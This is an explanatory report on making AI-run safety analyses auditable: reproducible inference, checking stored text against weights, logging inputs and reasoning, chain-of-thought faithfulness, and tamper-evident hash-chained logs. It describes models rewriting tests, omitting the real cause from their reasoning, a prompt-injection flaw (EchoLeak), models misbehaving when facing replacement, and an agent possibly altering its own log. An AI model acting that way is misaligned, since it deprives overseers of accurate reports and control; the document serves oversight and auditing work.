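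Cankaya found that, of these conditions, number format and precision had the largest effect, followed by the method of computing attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones). The GPU model came next, then batch size and the division across GPUs. Two cards of the same GPU model gave identical results even when different cloud companies owned them. A major update of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while a minor one changed nothing.

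Cankaya's list may be incomplete for a server that reuses earlier work. Many servers save the results of processing a piece of text and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. This would happen with the 10,000 requests in the invented example, since they all start with the same system prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared a model's scores with and without this reuse on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and only 3 of 14 pairs matched exactly. A developer would have to log the reuse or switch it off.

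### What identical outputs cost

A developer doesn't need to record the batch size if it makes the model's output independent of the server's load. Qin and colleagues define this property precisely. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and starting sampler state must produce scores that are identical to the last bit at every position, whatever else the server is doing. The definition doesn't require the scores to be correct, so a server with a bug can satisfy it by making the same mistake each time.

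Kernels that always add in the same order are slower. With them, Thinking Machines Lab's test server took 55 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, or 42 after some improvement, compared with 26 normally. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another serving program. Later measurements were worse. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests in which only one needed a reproducible answer. The server had to use the slower kernels for all eleven, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. On models spread over several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving.

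Their own system, Detent, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They observe that many fast kernels already give the same result whatever the batch, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that determine this switching and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, it can become much slower, in one case by a factor of more than four. When all 1,319 mathematics problems arrived at once, its throughput was 5.5% to 6.6% below normal.

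A safety analysis is closer to that last case than to a chat service, because nobody is waiting for an individual answer and the developer chooses how the requests arrive. The developer can therefore keep the batches fixed. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and makes runs reproducible by holding batch size and shape constant, and *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape for the same purpose. Either approach seems easier to justify for an overnight job on 10,000 transcripts than for a service with millions of users.

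Developers should test whichever method they pick on their own model. Qin and colleagues tried the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang on two small models. Three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in each of the four kinds of test on Gemma 3 4B. The tests covered batch size, splitting the prompt into pieces, reading text versus generating it, and reusing earlier work. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the normal modes of both programs.

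### Twelve flags, then nineteen

Suppose the auditor in the invented example reruns the whole analysis with the recorded weights and configuration, and the model flags 19 transcripts instead of the original 12. The auditor needs to know whether the set-up changed, perhaps because a log contained an alias, or whether the difference is due to chance.

A quick test treats each count as Poisson, the distribution of the number of rare, independent events in many trials. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the best estimates of the two variances are 12 and 19. The variance of the difference is their sum, 31, and the standard error is the square root of 31, or about 5.6. The observed difference of 7 is only 1.26 standard errors. Two runs of an unchanged set-up would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the gap does not show that the set-up changed.

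But the Poisson calculation may overstate the variation due to chance. It suits two separate sets of 10,000 transcripts, where the number of tampering cases also varies by chance. Here both runs read the same transcripts. If the model flags a transcript with probability *p*, that transcript adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the count, while the Poisson calculation adds *p*. A blatant case that the model always flags adds nothing, and a borderline case that it flags half the time adds 0.25.

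The auditor's earlier re-runs of the 20 wrongly cleared transcripts, in which only six verdicts varied, give some idea of how much the number of flagged transcripts changes between runs. If the 12 flagged transcripts would be flagged every time, and those six verdicts were the only ones in the whole set that could vary, the variance of one run's count would be 6 × 0.25, or 1.5. The difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 1.7. No run could flag more than 18, so a count of 19 would mean that something had changed. But nobody has re-run the other 9,968 transcripts, and some of those verdicts may vary too. Nine of those transcripts contain tampering that only the newer model found.

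It also matters which transcripts changed. If the set-up is the same in both runs, a transcript that gets two different verdicts is as likely to have gone from "flagged" to "cleared" as the other way. Suppose the 19 include all of the original 12. Then seven verdicts changed, all in the same direction. The chance of that is 1 in 64, the same as seven coin tosses all landing on the same side, and the auditor should look for a difference in the configuration. If the two lists have only six transcripts in common, six flags disappeared and 13 are new. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in six. The totals are 12 and 19 in both cases, so the auditor needs the verdict on every transcript from both runs.

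To find out whether the original count of 12 flagged transcripts was ordinary, the auditor has to repeat the run several times with nothing changed. If ten runs flag between 11 and 20 transcripts, 12 is within the normal range, but if they flag between 17 and 21, it needs explaining. Ten full runs would mean reading twenty billion tokens. The auditor could instead repeat the reading ten times for only the transcripts that any run has flagged and a random 1,000 of the others, which takes a little more reading than the original analysis. The developer is better placed to do this, because it has the model running in the right configuration at the time of the analysis. It could then store the range of results with the conclusion.

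### Checking the stored text against the weights

An auditor can also check whether the retained weights would have produced the stored text, without regenerating it. This avoids the main difficulty with a re-run, where one different token early on can change the rest of the text.

Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, relies on how common serving programs randomly choose tokens. For each candidate token, the program draws a random number, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the model's score for that token. It then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again.

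The auditor feeds the prompt and the stored output into the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text. At each position, the model computes a score ℓ for each possible token from the stored text so far. The auditor regenerates each token's random number *g* and calculates its total, *z* = ℓ + *Tg*, where *T* is the temperature. The stored token's mark is the highest total minus its own, so it is zero if the stored token has the highest total. Rounding differences produce a few small nonzero marks even in honest runs. The auditor averages the marks over many tokens and compares the average with that of runs known to be honest.

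Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models of 8 to 30 billion weights, with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between the original run and the check. The researchers also introduced faults on purpose, such as weights reduced to 4 bits, a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of the recorded 1.0. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the method detected the 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Subtler faults, such as cached values stored in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

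The method does less well if the auditor's hardware differs from the original. With a mixture of GPU types, it could still pick out large faults on all three models. On the 30-billion-weight model, however, the standard version missed the change in temperature and a simulated bug that made 1% of tokens a random pick between the two likeliest. Other ways of combining the marks recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers also left one honest set-up out of that model's comparison because a different serving program produced gaps about as large as one of the deliberate faults. An auditor who no longer knows which serving software and hardware the developer used has to tolerate larger gaps, and can then miss real faults.

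These error rates apply to whole batches of text. If each transcript in the invented example has about 500 tokens of notes, the full set has five million tokens, which is plenty to show whether the claimed model wrote the notes. The notes on a single transcript are only enough to detect crude faults. If someone changed one stored verdict from "tampering" to "none", the altered word would probably have a noticeable gap, but the researchers did not test that.

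If the developer did not keep the seeds, the auditor can still measure how probable the stored tokens are under the model. For some faults this takes five to ten times as much text as checking with seeds, and a dishonest developer can defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. At a temperature of zero no seed is needed, since the stored token should have the highest score.

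A developer can prepare for a stronger check by saving fingerprints, short summaries of the model's internal state, while the analysis runs. Karvonen and colleagues used fingerprints to detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. The fingerprints took less than half a byte per token on matching hardware and up to 30 bytes in the hardest case. A match proves that the model processed the text but not that it wrote it, because a developer could write any text, run the model over it and save genuine fingerprints. Token-DiFR doesn't have this weakness.

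If the developer has recorded everything on Cankaya's list, the auditor can check whether the recomputed values match exactly instead of relying on statistics. Comparing a hash of one set of values from deep inside the model is enough. The auditor doesn't need the original GPUs either, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. The program exactly reproduced the values inside a small open model. So far it handles only models that use all their weights for every token, and most of the largest models use only some of them at a time.

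Cankaya also works out how many records an auditor should sample. If a developer misreports a fraction *p* of its records and the auditor recomputes *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, recomputing 3,200 gives a 96% chance of catching one. In the invented example, if the notes on 20 of the 10,000 transcripts had not come from the claimed model, the auditor would have to recompute about 1,400 for a 95% chance. People checking the notes by rereading transcripts would need a sample of the same size, but recomputing takes machine time instead of theirs.

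All of this requires access to the weights, which developers of closed models guard. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, and accepting rounding differences within a set tolerance. Cryptographic proofs would in principle remove the need for access, but they are far too slow for this use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token on a model of 7 billion weights, so 500 tokens of notes would take about 15 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that handles a model of 70 billion weights by proving only a few randomly chosen pieces of the computation, but with 3 of 161 pieces sampled, it would catch a single false piece 1.9% of the time.

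A match between the text and the weights doesn't show that the verdict was right, and neither does a matching re-run. Both of Kong and Cao's models gave recurring answers to repeated questions, but neither passed the tests of whether those answers were properly grounded in the web pages, so Kong and Cao withheld both models' scores.

### When the developer retires the model

A developer that retires a model may only stop serving it to customers, or may also delete the weights. If the developer keeps the weights, an auditor can still recheck an analysis by running the model on private hardware for a few days. Once the weights are deleted, the auditor can no longer re-run the analysis or check the stored text against the model.

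Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, promises to keep the weights of its models. According to the text quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, the promise covers all publicly released models and, from then on, all models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least the lifetime of the company. Anthropic did not promise to keep old models in service, because the cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the promise to preserve weights.

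In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He added that much remained to be done, especially in finding practical ways to give people some access to old models.

Anthropic's pledge to preserve the weights of its publicly released models covers a good part of what an auditor needs, although the company made it for other reasons. If one of those models reads the transcripts behind a safety conclusion, its weights should still exist when someone questions that conclusion, provided Anthropic still exists. The company's stated reasons include users who value a particular model, research, the welfare of the models, and the finding that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

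It is unclear which unreleased Anthropic models count as having had "significant internal use". The doubtful cases include a version trained to grade transcripts and used for a single report, and early versions tested during training, such as the one behind the January break-in. A developer could remove the doubt by counting any model that a published safety conclusion relies on.

The pledge also covers only the weights. An auditor who receives the right weights in 2028 will still need the system prompt, the scaffold, the seeds, and software that runs the model as it ran in 2026. With the weights and seeds but not the old software, the auditor can use the statistical check, which has a larger margin of error. An auditor with only the weights can run the model on the same transcripts, but can't tell whether a different verdict comes from chance or from a different set-up.

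## Recording what the model was given and what it produced on the way

An auditor who has the right weights and the full configuration still needs the text that went into the model, because the model's conclusion depends on all the text in its context. In a long analysis, most of that text comes from outside the system prompt. The model opens files, receives tool results, and may read notes from other AI agents and messages from staff. It also writes much more than its final conclusion, and some of that writing can show an auditor where the conclusion came from.

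### What goes into the analysis

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. They point out that the input comes partly from the benchmark (the set of test tasks), partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model, so it can be hard to work out afterwards exactly what the agent saw. The same difficulty arises when an AI analyses safety transcripts.

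The record has to contain the transcripts as the model received them, which may differ from the transcripts on the developer's disk. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) had three AI judges grade other models' reasoning, and cut each reasoning text to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, to keep the prompts short. One model's median reasoning text was 3,818 tokens, so the judges would have seen only about a quarter of a typical one. Young reports the cut, so readers can allow for it. An auditor can do the same only if the developer records what its scaffold cut.

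The developer also has to keep the rule it used to choose the transcripts, preferably as the code that applied it, and a list of what the rule left out. In the invented example, the auditor could then see whether the 10,000 transcripts covered every programming task the developer ran or only a selection.

Tool results belong in the record word for word, including error messages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks whose error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed that the task was a test, which researchers noticed only later. A log of only the successful results would have left this out.

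Instructions from staff are easy to lose because people often give them in passing. Suppose an engineer typed this halfway through the analysis: "These tasks often let the user relax the checks." The remark might explain why the model accepted the excuse in 14 of the wrongly cleared transcripts. If the developer kept only the system prompt, the auditor would attribute those errors to the model.

The transcripts can contain instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden commands, and the assistant would reveal private data after reading it. The public advisories do not make clear whether the assistant mistook the commands for a request from its user or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators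 would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to find out. An analysing model is in a similar position because it reads text written by the model under test. In the 14 transcripts, that text included a false claim about what the user wanted.

### Why a link is not a record

Suppose the analysing model opened a page on the developer's internal website that listed which kinds of tampering count as minor, and the log contains only the page's address. A month after the release, staff tighten the list so that rewriting a check counts as serious. Eighteen months later the auditor follows the address, reads the new list, and concludes that the model ignored its own criteria, although it had followed the list as it stood on the day. If staff had instead loosened the list, a verdict that broke the original rules would now look correct.

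Website owners can change or remove pages without telling the developer, and the same search can return different results to two users on the same day. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived versions of public pages from the time of the incident. They also want developers to keep what a tool returned to the agent, any information the tool used to personalise the result, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction.

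An archived copy of a web page may differ from what the model was given, because the tool that fetched the page may have dropped the tables or kept only the first part. The safest record is therefore the text the tool returned, with the address and the time it was fetched. A link is enough if it points to a fixed version of a file, such as one revision in a version-control system, and if the developer keeps that system for as long as the record.

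Researchers who expect others to check their work already save what their models were given. Wang and colleagues kept their 100 lung cancer cases as fixed snapshots, so that later changes to a patient's file could not alter the data the AI system and the physicians had used. Kong and Cao stored screenshots of each web page their models audited and a catalogue of its visible elements with fixed identifiers, so anyone can look up an element that a model cited even if the page has since changed.

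### What the model writes before its conclusion

The table adds some invented findings to the example. In this version, the developer had several copies of the analysing model each read some of the transcripts and pass notes to another copy, which wrote the conclusion.

| Intermediate output | What an auditor could find in the example |
|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | In the six transcripts whose notes never mention the altered file, the model's reasoning does mention it in two and then drops the subject |
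| Score and notes for each transcript | The verdicts on 14 transcripts rely on a request that no user made |
| Notes passed between agents | One reader called a case "possibly deliberate", and the agent that wrote the conclusion left this out |
| Drafts | The first draft rated the risk "low to moderate" |
| Abandoned runs | Earlier runs of the whole analysis gave a higher rating |
| Human edits to the final text | A member of staff, not the model, added the word "minor" |

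If a human editor wrote the word "minor", running the model again will not reproduce it, and the auditor could waste days looking for a fault in the configuration. The developer can avoid this by storing the model's last version next to the published one, along with who changed it and why.

For the scores, Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, its rubric (the written rules for scoring) and its decision, because grading itself is often a source of variation. Dubois and colleagues advise developers to make the grader write its explanation before its score and cite the passage that supports it. Graders sometimes report something that isn't in the transcript, and a citation lets a person check quickly. In the invented example, the grader would have had to cite a line in which the user asked for a looser check, but the only candidates were lines by the model under test. A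 simple program could have detected that the cited line wasn't the user's.

Developers who want to save space or protect secrets may keep a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation a user sees. They warn that each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may remove the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that an auditor would use to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This warning is plausible, but their experiments did not cover summaries. In the example, a summary could easily leave out the two passing mentions of the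 altered file.

A developer that uses its own model can keep the raw text of the model's reasoning, but one that uses another company's model may get only a summary. Davies and Bearman (2026) say in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold the raw text, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

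### Abandoned runs

A developer that runs an analysis several times and keeps only one result can mislead an auditor even if the stored record is genuine. Suppose the evidence is mixed, and the model rates the risk "low" in one run out of five on average and "moderate" in the others. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs returns "low" is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.67 for five runs, 0.89 for ten and 0.99 for twenty.

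The auditor would learn almost nothing from the stored run, even though it would pass every check described so far. Its inputs would be complete, its chain of thought would lead to the conclusion, and a comparison of the text with the weights would confirm that the claimed model wrote it. The model returns "low" nine times out of ten on strong evidence and two times out of ten on the mixed evidence. If the developer ran the analysis once, a "low" is therefore 4.5 times as likely with the strong evidence as with the mixed. If the developer ran it ten times and kept a "low", that result is only about 1.1 times as likely with the strong evidence (a probability of almost 1, against 0.89).

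With all ten runs on file, the auditor would usually see the problem at once, because a model that returns "low" one time in five will return it in five or more of ten runs only about 3% of the time.

Staff can skew results without being dishonest. It is reasonable to stop a run after noticing a mistake in the prompt, correct it and start again. But if staff look for mistakes only after an unwelcome result, the effect is much the same as picking the result they like. An auditor can recognise this pattern only if the developer recorded each stopped run, the reason for stopping it and any verdict it had reached.

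The same thing can happen within a single analysis. In one pass, the model would flag an average of three of the six borderline transcripts in the example. If the scaffold sends every flagged transcript back for a second reading and keeps the flag only when both readings agree, the average falls to one and a half. This rule may be a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but a log of only the final verdicts would not show that it had also removed correct flags.

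Kong and Cao fixed the number of outputs in advance and included all of them in the total. They counted any answer that their program could not read as wrong, and never retried or repaired one. By contrast, the software in the guide by Dubois and colleagues automatically repeats a request if the answer comes back in the wrong format. Dubois and colleagues also suggest removing incomplete runs when preparing the logs, though they add that the right choice depends on the purpose of the analysis.

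Leaving out incomplete runs could do a lot of harm to an analysis of sabotage, though it may do little to a study of how often models refuse tasks. Suppose the developer in the example had started 10,300 tasks, and 300 crashed. If 12 of those crashed because the model under test broke the test program while rewriting it, then the discarded runs contain as many cases of tampering as the published analysis. The developer can still exclude crashed runs from its statistics if it keeps them and records the exclusion.

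A developer may also want to show one run as an illustration. Wang and colleagues presented a single archived run of their system on one patient, described it as an illustration, and drew their general findings from the full set of cases. That seems an acceptable way to present a chosen run. Checking that the developer's list of runs is complete is a separate problem, because a reviewer can't find an unlogged run by reading the log.

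### Whether the chain of thought shows why

A stored chain of thought might say that the model cleared a transcript "because the user asked for the change." An auditor can rely on this as the reason only if the chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought faithful.

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
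2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they treat the hint as the cause.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In a 2025 experiment that Young describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. (The experiment's first author, Chen, is not the Chen of the study of automated researchers.) In another part of the experiment, training led the models to cheat more often by using hints, but they admitted it in under 2% of cases.

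Young extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the chain of thought as crediting the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier experiment. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge applied a broader standard.

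How often models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a claim that the model had given the answer in an earlier conversation. This last result matters when agents pass notes to each other. If one agent tells the next that an earlier pass cleared a transcript, the verdict may influence the second agent without appearing in its reasoning, so an auditor needs the notes as well as the reasoning.

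These percentages depend on the grader. For the hints about a professor, Sonnet's grading gave 53.9%, while Young's other method, which used keyword rules followed by the three AI judges, gave 97.3%. The keyword rules counted any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Young stored and published the raw outputs, so others can regrade them by their own standard.

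*Lie to Me* also compares the chain of thought with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning text mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the answer about 28.6%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. Part of the gap may exist because answers to multiple-choice questions leave little room for explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer that stored only the answers would have lost most mentions of the hint.

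*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticises the hint test. It uses the professor hint on three small models and argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint may lead the model to look for reasons in favour of the hinted answer, and those reasons may then produce the answer. The chain of thought would then be accurate but incomplete, because it would omit the hint that started the search. The paper also warns that checks for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

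Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 200 programming tasks that asked whether a piece of code had a security flaw, and found a pattern in the model's internal values that correlated with its reasoning stating a flaw. They then removed the pattern while the model worked on 59 tasks. The verdict changed on 15 tasks, compared with between 5 and 11 when they removed random patterns of the same kind. In 13 of the 27 cases where the reasoning had stated a flaw, it no longer did. Two runs with nothing removed gave identical text, so chance variation doesn't explain the changes. This suggests that the stated reasoning has some connection with what drives the verdict, but the margin over the random patterns is modest, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the reasoning is faithful.

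Newer models may make the question harder. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models and can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should publish, including a score for faithfulness. Between them, the three companies have reported each indicator at least once, but none reports all five. Outsiders can't check the published scores without the raw reasoning text.

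A stored chain of thought often gives an accurate account of why the model reached its conclusion, but it sometimes leaves out the deciding factor, so it isn't enough to establish the reason. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions and open models, so how often this happens could be quite different for a frontier model that reads 200,000-token transcripts.

### What unfaithful reasoning is still good for

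An auditor can show that a stated reason is false without knowing whether it influenced the model's verdict. Re-reading the 14 transcripts was enough to show that no user had made the request cited in the notes. The developer presented those notes as support for its conclusion, so the conclusion loses that support whether or not the false claim influenced the model.

An admission of influence is also stronger evidence than silence. Suppose the auditor suspects that the engineer's remark about relaxed checks swayed the model on one transcript, and puts the chance at 30% before reading the reasoning. That is within the range in Young's study, where hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. If the reasoning says that the verdict follows from the remark, that more or less settles the matter. If it doesn't mention the remark, the auditor can use the average rate at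 which models admit influence, 69.7%. A swayed model would then stay silent 30.3% of the time, and we assume an unswayed one always would. The chance that the remark had an effect falls to 0.3 × 0.303 / (0.3 × 0.303 + 0.7), or about 11%. For pressure from an earlier verdict, which models admit only 35.5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 22%.

To go further, the auditor has to experiment on the model. One way is to repeat the hint test, running the model on the disputed transcripts several times with the engineer's remark and several times without it, and compare the verdicts. Young also describes an older method, in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it, and check whether the answer changes. How much the reasoning affected the answer varied considerably between tasks. An auditor could use this method on a single verdict, for instance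 by deleting the sentence about the user's request and letting the model continue.

Even a faithful record of a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that a checker will notice a mistake in it, particularly if the checker is another AI. In the security study, Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked it to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models whose work it judged, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the model had claimed that hidden null characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three jurors accepted this, but the functions involved stop at the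 same null character, so the overflow can't happen. A stricter rubric that required quotations from the code made the opposite error and accepted almost nothing. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well.

AI graders do better on simpler questions than on security flaws. When Dubois and colleagues built a grader to detect whether a model had refused a task, its labels agreed with a researcher's on 99% of 400 samples. (The guide names GPT-5 as the grader in one sentence but gives Claude Sonnet 4's score in the next, which shows how easily a grader's identity can become unclear.) Detecting whether a model altered a test file is probably more like detecting a refusal, but judging whether the alteration was "minor" is more like judging security flaws, so a person should read the reasoning behind those judgments.

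### What researchers ask of logs

Ezell and colleagues' 2025 paper, written for people who investigate incidents with AI agents, gives the most detailed list of what an examiner needs. They want a complete record of the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that parses answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which component failed. They also want documentation of the system and its changes, access to the model in severe cases, and information about each tool, its version and its errors.

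They link each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. Prompts, web pages and tool errors can reveal problems in the agent's circumstances, while scaffold logs can reveal problems in its design. The model's reasoning, its actions, and metadata such as timestamps can help identify every kind of cause. They consider the seeds, the temperature and access to the model useful mainly for reconstructing an incident.

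The paper also sorts an agent's own errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and says these labels describe visible faults and do not imply a human-like mind. In the example, the 14 transcripts with the false request look like failures of understanding. The six whose notes ignore the altered file look like failures of observation, but the scaffold may have removed the file from the model's input, so an auditor needs the exact input to check.

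Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a limited period, and longer if an investigation begins or if the agent works in a setting where incidents are more likely or more severe. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time of storing business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. This advice balances investigators' needs against users' privacy. It doesn't fit the invented example well, because the doubts arose after eighteen months and the transcripts came from tests, which usually involve less personal data. A developer that rents its analysing model should also not rely on the provider's copy, since some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing.

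The guide by Dubois and colleagues comes closest to official guidance on evaluation logs. Its co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It explains how to analyse logs rather than what to archive, but most of its steps produce records worth keeping. The analyst writes down the question, filters the logs, reads some by hand, refines the question, builds a grader, tests it against human labels and only then uses the results. The guide advises including cases the grader did not flag when testing it, to find what it misses, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. If the developer in the example had kept records of such a test, the auditor could see whether anyone had measured the misses before the release.

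Kirgis and colleagues used stored logs to find flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated customers of an airline. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed. AI judges read the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official solution, but not the recorded result, and people then checked each finding. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed, for instance because the official solution broke the airline's own rules. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original scores alone would have understated the agents' performance by about half, and in a safety evaluation such an error would make a model look less capable of harm than it is.

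They recommend common log formats and want developers to release evaluation logs with every model. To protect trade secrets and private data, developers could remove sensitive passages or let only independent evaluators see the full text. Removing passages makes rechecking harder, because the edited log no longer shows exactly what the model read. The developer would also have to keep the original and give the auditor access to it.

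Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how much a grader's outputs vary when it reads the same logs repeatedly, and what causes the variation. Until there is a general answer, a developer can estimate the variation only from its own repeated runs.

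## Showing that the record is complete and unaltered

An auditor who re-reads the notes on the wrongly cleared transcripts learns little if someone has since rewritten them or the developer filed only some of them. Before relying on a record, the auditor has to find out whether it is complete, whether anyone has changed it, and who could have changed it.

A record is *complete* if it contains everything within a stated scope. A complete record of "every verdict from the run of 3 March" covers much less than one of "every run, including those we stopped". A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed its contents since it was written. *Custody* concerns who has held the record since then and who could have edited or deleted it.

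In the invented example, the record is incomplete if the developer ran the analysis ten times and filed only one run. It lacks integrity if an engineer later changed a verdict from "flagged" to "cleared". Custody is poor if the only copy is on a server where the release team can edit it, even if nobody on the team does.

### How a hash chain works

Integrity is the easiest of these to secure. The usual tool is a hash chain, a log in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so the last hash depends on everything in the log. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that a reader can check on paper.

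Suppose the log has three entries, each consisting of the transcript's number followed by the digit 1 for "flagged" or 0 for "cleared". An entry's hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry, is divided by 997. The first entry has no previous hash, so its calculation uses 0 instead.

| Verdict | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 4071, cleared | 40710 | 0 × 31 + 40,710 = 40,710 | 830 |
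| Transcript 4072, flagged | 40721 | 830 × 31 + 40,721 = 66,451 | 649 |
| Transcript 4073, cleared | 40730 | 649 × 31 + 40,730 = 60,849 | 32 |

On the day of the analysis, the developer sends the last hash, 32, to a regulator. Eighteen months later an auditor checks the log:

1. The auditor takes the three entries from the developer's file and repeats the calculation.
2. If the result is 32, the entries are the ones that the developer sealed.
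3. If an engineer has changed transcript 4072 to "cleared", the second entry is now 40720. Its hash becomes 648 and the last hash becomes 1, which doesn't match.

Deleting an entry, adding one or swapping two would also change the last hash. The toy function is easy to cheat because about one altered log in a thousand would still produce 32, so a forger could quickly find one. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

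The regulator's copy of the last hash is essential because an engineer who can edit the log can also recalculate every later hash. This takes a fraction of a second for 10,000 entries, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. A developer should also send out the latest hash often, because staff can rewrite entries without leaving a trace until a hash covering them has been sent.

A matching chain doesn't show that an entry was true. If the scaffold misread the model's answer on transcript 4072 and logged "cleared", the chain preserves the wrong verdict. The false claims about users who had asked for looser checks, in the notes on 14 transcripts, would also pass the chain check.

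The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. A log that covers only one run out of ten can still form a perfect chain. To help catch omissions, the developer can log the start of every run before any result exists, so that a run that staff stopped leaves an entry with no ending. This works well when staff are careless, but dishonest staff can skip the start entry too. An auditor should therefore compare the log with records the developer keeps for another purpose, such as computing usage. One run in the example reads two billion tokens. If the usage records for the week of that run show twenty billion, the auditor has up to nine possible unlogged runs to ask about. The comparison is rough because other work may use the same model and small runs are easy to miss. A trial run on 500 transcripts would add only 5% to the total.

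### Who writes the log and who holds it

An analysing model often has tools that let it run commands and edit files. If its log is on the same machine, the model can change it, perhaps while clearing disk space or trying to hide a mistake. The developer can avoid this by having the program that relays the model's messages and tool calls record each one on another machine, where the model has no account. The auditor can then compare the model's own notes with a log the model did not write.

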